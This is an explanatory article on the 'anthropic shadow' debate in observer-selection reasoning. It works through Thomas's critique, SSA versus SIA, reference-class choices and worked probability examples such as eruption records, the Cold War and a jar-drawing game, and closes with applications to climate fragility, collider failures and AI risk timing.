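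The numerical difference for collider safety is modest. Tegmark and Bostrom started from a limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years. They combined it with the Brookhaven safety report's suggestion that natural processes would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which limits the annual risk from accelerators to no more than 10⁻¹². At the 0.1% level, survival since the Big Bang gives a limit of about one catastrophe in 2 billion years, which would halve that figure. Thomas's argument matters more for Hut and Rees's argument, since on Thomas's view the survival of our past light cone is good evidence after all.

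The figure of 10⁻¹² has other weaknesses. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent points out that under conservative assumptions the Brookhaven report supports a ratio of ten rather than 1,000. Nobody has shown that the chance that those assumptions are correct is small compared with 10⁻¹². He also disputes that 10⁻¹² is reassuringly small when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

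Kent's main objection is that the Earth's formation date is evidence about catastrophes only if they can strike before a planet forms as well as after. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist, so a high rate of impacts would not make observers more likely to live on early planets. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it had planets yet. The Earth's survival is evidence about both kinds of hazard. For a hazard that threatens only existing planets, 4.6 billion years of survival would rule out values of τ below about 1.5 billion years at the 5% level.

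### When catastrophes affect the timing of observers

In his replies, Thomas assumes that the time observers take to evolve does not depend on the rate of catastrophes. Tegmark and Bostrom make the same assumption, as do Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who justify it by saying that they are examining natural risks.

This is biologically doubtful. Ćirković and colleagues note that the Chicxulub impact probably left the Earth unsuitable for observers to evolve for some time afterwards. But the impact may also have been necessary for humans to evolve at all. Ćirković argued that only a small range of impactors at that date could have led to modern humans, presumably because a smaller one would have spared the dinosaurs and a larger one would have killed the early mammals too. The fact that observers exist by now is further evidence for a low catastrophe rate if catastrophes mostly delay observers,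 but evidence for a high rate if catastrophes mostly hasten them.

To overturn Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most conservative bound on the rate of human extinction, 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, such an effect would have to make observers about a million times as likely to appear within 200,000 years at that rate as at 10⁻⁸. They also give a tighter bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but it rests on a likelihood ratio of only ten to one, and a tenfold effect would cancel that evidence.

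Jack's estimate is less vulnerable because he has a record of the eruptions themselves. If two planets have had the same eruptions at the same times, observers should be equally likely to have appeared on both, whatever the underlying chance of an eruption. Given the record, the timing of observers therefore provides no further information about P. This reasoning would fail if erosion had removed part of the record, or if the geological activity that causes eruptions also helped keep a planet habitable.

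The same reasoning applies to the example in which humans can evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact. Suppose that impacts never end life for good, and that humans appear as soon as such a gap occurs. They will eventually appear on every planet, whatever its rate of impacts, so a geologist who studies only the last 10 million years will learn nothing about that rate. But the time humans took to appear is informative. If impacts come every 100 million years on average, there is a 90% chance that the planet's first 10 million years are quiet and humans appear at once. If impacts come every 5 million years, the chance is 14%. The geologist can avoid the bias by studying the planet's whole history.

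## Whether the reply depends on a theory of self-location

Thomas expects some readers to dispute a premise behind the comparison between the volcano and the coin. When Jacob estimates the bias of his coin, he assumes that if the chance of heads is p, he should give heads a probability of p before he sees the flip. The comparison requires Jill on Mars to reason the same way about eruptions. When the number of people depends on chance, this seemingly obvious premise can conflict with an equally natural one.

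### When chance decides how many people exist

Thomas shows the conflict by imagining that Jacob knows the relevant facts about the world but not which person in it he is. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will ever live, ten if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and Jacob is one of them either way. His probability for heads can match the coin's chance of one half before he learns that he is Jacob or afterwards, but not both. If he starts at one half, learning that he is Jacob raises his probability for heads to 91%, because "I am Jacob" is ten times as likely after heads (one in ten) as after tails (one in 100). To end at one half, he would have to start at one in eleven.

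Eruptions raise the same problem, because a fatal one reduces the number of people who ever live. If Jill should match her beliefs to the chances before she knows who she is, then once she does, she should assign fatal eruptions a probability higher than their chance, and her estimate would differ from Jacob's.

Thomas holds that people's degrees of belief should match the chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are, and accepts whatever follows for the strange state of not knowing. Under the alternative, people would have to consider whether a coin toss might affect how many people will ever live before they could trust the odds. This is a good reason to prefer Thomas's choice, though it will not persuade someone who is willing to accept that awkward consequence.

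In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas turns the choice into a rule that known chances fix a person's beliefs when her evidence picks out exactly one person at one time in each world it leaves open. He applies the rule to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is how probable she should think heads is when she first wakes.

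If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would know exactly where she was, so under the rule she would give heads a probability of one half. The same would hold if she learned that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails, since this picks out one moment in each world. Monday after heads is therefore as probable as Monday after tails and as probable as Tuesday after tails, so each gets one third. Philosophers who answer one half have to explain why Beauty should distrust the chance of heads once she knows the day, or why she should not update on the day in the usual Bayesian way. But their answer has able defenders, so the puzzle supports Thomas's rule only for readers who already lean towards one third.

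Thomas also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who defends a similar view on different grounds, using a rule designed to cover people who have lost track of the time.

### The doomsday argument

Thomas's choice matters most for the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than the known risks suggest. In Thomas's version, the number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 quadrillion. I learn that I am the 70 billionth. If I was equally likely to be any of these people, my chance of having this birth rank was one in 100 billion in the smaller world and one in 100 quadrillion in the larger. My rank therefore favours an early end by a million to one.

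This reasoning uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from a set of observers, called your reference class, in whichever world is actual. SSA does not specify whether this class should contain all humans, all intelligent beings or some narrower group, and the choice can change the conclusion.

The usual way to resist the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours worlds with more observers. Here it favours the larger world by a million to one, which exactly cancels the evidence from your birth rank. A well-known drawback is that someone who follows SIA will strongly prefer any theory on which the universe is crowded, just because it offers more chances to exist. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe this as the problem of the "Presumptuous Philosopher" in *On the foundations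 of anthropic reasoning*.

Thomas's rule avoids the doomsday argument without SIA. Under the rule, once I know my birth rank, I should give an early end its known chance of one half. The rule also implies that before I knew my rank, I should have favored the larger world by a million to one, so it agrees with SIA in practice where the chances are known. Thomas objects mainly to the usual arguments for SIA, which assume that I discover that I exist, as if someone had drawn the world's population at random from a stock of possible people. But perhaps I can know that I exist without looking at the world, in which case my existence is not evidence for anything.

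### Testing the shadow under both assumptions

The resemblance to SIA made some readers suspect that the whole reply depended on it. In the online discussion of Thomas's paper in September 2024, the writer Scott Alexander asked whether the paper was just applying SIA without naming it. If so, anyone who preferred SSA could keep the anthropic shadow.

The Cold War gives a simple test. Suppose that a billion people live before it and that, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. The risk of extinction was either 99% or 10%, and both were equally likely at the outset. Survival therefore had a probability of 1% if the risk was high and 90% if it was low. SSA and SIA agree for someone born afterwards, because every world she might be in contains two billion people. Both give the high risk a probability of 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. Under either assumption, she would be wrong to go on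 treating the two risks as equally likely on the grounds that she could only have found herself in a surviving world. SSA and SIA differ only before she takes into account that she was born after the Cold War. At that stage, SSA gives the high risk 50% and SIA gives it 35%, because a high risk means fewer people on average.

Trammell answered Alexander with a similar case. A world has one person in each of two periods, and the chance of extinction between them is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. Someone in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.45), or 5/14, under both SSA and SIA. If her survival were no evidence about the risk, that probability would stay at 1/2.

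Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this agreement depends on there being only one planet. With two planets that share the same unknown risk, a survivor in the second period should assign the higher risk a probability of 0.385 under SSA but 0.357 (still 5/14) under SIA. The answers differ because the survivor does not know what happened on the other planet. She is one of three people who ever live if life there died out, and one of four if it survived. Under SSA, she is more likely to find herself in this position if the population is smaller, and small populations are more common when the risk is high.

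Trammell replied that the gap comes from the doomsday argument, and made this clearer by changing the two possible risks to 1/2 and zero. The probability of the higher risk is then:

| | SSA, first period | SSA, second period | SIA, first period | SIA, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 60% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Two planets | 62.5% | 37% | 50% | 33% |

Before anyone has survived anything, the estimate of catastrophe risk is higher under SSA than under SIA, because a larger share of the people in short-lived worlds live in the first period. Once a survivor knows how many people there will be, this difference disappears if there is one planet, but some of it remains if there are two. In both cases the estimate falls further under SSA than under SIA, whereas an anthropic shadow should make it fall less than it would for an ordinary event such as rain.

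Finnveden found this compelling. The gap also vanishes if each planet's risk is settled independently, and becomes very small if the reference class includes a large population whose size does not depend on who survives. Finnveden added that even under SSA, Jack and Jill should agree with each other if they use the same reference class and it treats them alike.

### The reference class that restores it

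One version of SSA brings the shadow back. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford found that this result requires two assumptions that the 2010 paper doesn't state. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets, and the second is that the reference class contains only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history.

The record of one eruption in 11 generations shows how much the choice of class matters. Suppose that there are a great many planets like Jack's Earth, all with the same chance P of an eruption and a 10% chance of surviving each one. The record then favours one value of P over the other as follows:

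| Assumption | One eruption in 11 generations | Two eruptions in 22 generations |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 | 5,200 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| SSA, with everyone who ever lives | 7.8 to 1 for P = 1/11 | 560 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| SSA, with only the observer's own generation | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 | 15 to 1 for P = 1/2 |

SIA gives the same result as an ordinary coin. With everyone in the reference class, the doomsday argument weakens the evidence against frequent eruptions by a factor of about nine, because planets with frequent eruptions have fewer inhabitants in total. That factor stays the same as the record grows, so a long record still outweighs it. The evidence favours the chance that is 5.5 times the recorded frequency only in the last row. There are so many planets that some will have an eleventh generation whatever P is, and a class restricted to that generation leaves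 out the earlier generations, whose inclusion would show how few planets get that far.

Crisford sees two problems with such a class. First, it is hard to define outside a toy model. An alien living "at the same point in history" as us could be one living 4.5 billion years after its planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after its species acquired language. Second, Bostrom, one of the originators of the anthropic shadow, held in *Anthropic Bias* that anthropic arguments are scientifically respectable only if their conclusions do not depend much on the choice of reference class, and rejected the doomsday argument because it fails this test. Crisford argues that Bostrom should reject the anthropic shadow by the same standard, because it needs a very narrow class just as the doomsday argument needs a very broad one.

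Brewer and colleagues give a more recent reason to distrust the narrow class. Their method combines the probability that a particular observer exists with the probability of picking that observer from the reference class. They argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They support this with examples and intuitive arguments, and leave a formal theory for later. The narrow class, which contains only the observer's own generation, seems too small by their standard because the question is how often planets last that long. If the class includes everyone, their method gives the middle row of the table.

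Alexander was more sympathetic to the shadow. The universe probably does contain many planets, and any reasoning about one's place in the world may require strange choices of reference class. On this view, the shadow might be real and about as weird as the other anthropic paradoxes. Trammell doubted even that, and expected any principle that supported the shadow to have stranger implications than SSA or SIA. Neither Trammell nor Finnveden found an argument for such a principle in the 2010 paper.

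Large universes pose a different difficulty for Thomas. If distant planets contain near-perfect copies of Jack, his evidence fits more than one person, and Thomas's rule does not apply directly. Thomas accepts that people should then favour worlds with more copies of themselves, and calls this the least satisfying part of the theory. This preference doesn't change the result in the volcano case. The expected number of planets with Jack's record is proportional to the probability of getting that record on one planet, so favouring worlds with more copies gives the top row of the table again.

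### Fine-tuning

Alexander also asked how Thomas would explain why we live on a habitable planet. If 99.9% of planets cannot support life, it seems a remarkable coincidence that we live on one that can. The usual explanation is that observers could not have found themselves anywhere else. Alexander asked why, if selection makes us overestimate how common life-friendly conditions are, it would not also make us underestimate how common deadly events are.

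Trammell answered that both facts tell us about the Earth. Our survival is evidence that this planet has a suitable atmosphere and few deadly eruptions. We would be wrong to infer that other planets are equally hospitable, but we don't need that inference to estimate the risk of an eruption here.

This works well if planets differ in their eruption rates, as they surely do. It is less decisive for a hazard with the same rate everywhere, such as vacuum decay, because the Earth's risk is then the same as the typical risk, and the choice of reference class matters again. Even so, Crisford objects to treating our existence as certain on every hypothesis, because the large number of planets would then do nothing to explain why we live on a habitable one.

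### Choosing without updating

The commenter quila suggested that people could avoid the dispute about probabilities by leaving their prior unchanged and asking which policy does best, weighting each possible world by how likely they are to be alive in it. If the risk is equally likely to be high or low, they should still usually act as if it is low, because more of the people who face the choice live in low-risk worlds.

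Howard's jar game, where survivors choose between another draw and a fixed 10% risk of death, shows that this leads to the same decisions as updating. Suppose 1,000 people play, half with jars that are 5% red and half with jars that are 25% red, and nobody knows which jar they have. Before the first draw, the average risk from drawing is 15%, so the fixed risk looks better. After ten draws, about 299 players with the safer jars and 28 with the more dangerous ones are still alive. About 22 of these survivors will die if they all draw again, compared with about 33 if they all take the fixed risk.

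A planner who chose a policy for everyone before the game began would therefore tell players who survive ten draws to draw again. A survivor who updates makes the same decision, because the probability that she has a safer jar is now 91%, up from before the game, and her risk on the next draw has fallen to 6.7%. Drawing again becomes the better option after five safe draws.

Thomas's paper persuaded others in the discussion besides Howard. Eli Rose, who had posted the paper there, was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with it entirely. Owen Cotton-Barratt had long found the anthropic shadow suspicious, but Crisford's critique had not fully settled the matter for him. He thought Thomas was the first to explain both why the argument for the shadow seems to work and why it fails.

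### Later uses of the shadow

Some writers draw further conclusions from the anthropic shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that it may hide the true rate of natural catastrophes, but thinks correcting for it usually matters little. The correction would shorten the estimate of the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to 100, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin is more worried about what the paper calls anthropic fragility. If we have survived by luck, a catastrophe that would sterilise the Earth may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action might set it off. The paper's main example is runaway global warming.

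Thomas's argument removes the anthropic shadow as a reason to fear that the Earth is fragile. Suppose the Earth is equally likely to be fragile, with only a 1% chance of having lasted this long, or robust, and certain to have lasted. Survival is then 100 times as likely if the Earth is robust, so the probability that it is fragile drops from 50% to about 1%. Climate science could still show that the Earth is fragile if the physical evidence were strong enough to outweigh the record of survival.

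A particle collider that keeps breaking down is a similar case. Suppose it fails ten times in a row, through unrelated accidents that each had a 10% chance. The probability that people are alive and have seen ten failures is one in ten billion, whether the collider is harmless or would destroy the world if it worked. The failures are therefore not evidence that it is deadly, though they may seem to be because survivors of a deadly collider could only ever have seen it fail. They are better evidence for something that would make them likely, such as bad wiring or sabotage.

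Even if advanced AI would kill everyone, the existence of people today gives them no reason to expect that something will delay it, because they can exist now whether or not a delay is coming. Some people think otherwise because they also apply the anthropic shadow to the future. They argue that anyone alive in a few decades must look back on a history in which something delayed advanced AI, perhaps a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips or a terrorist attack that turned the world against the technology.
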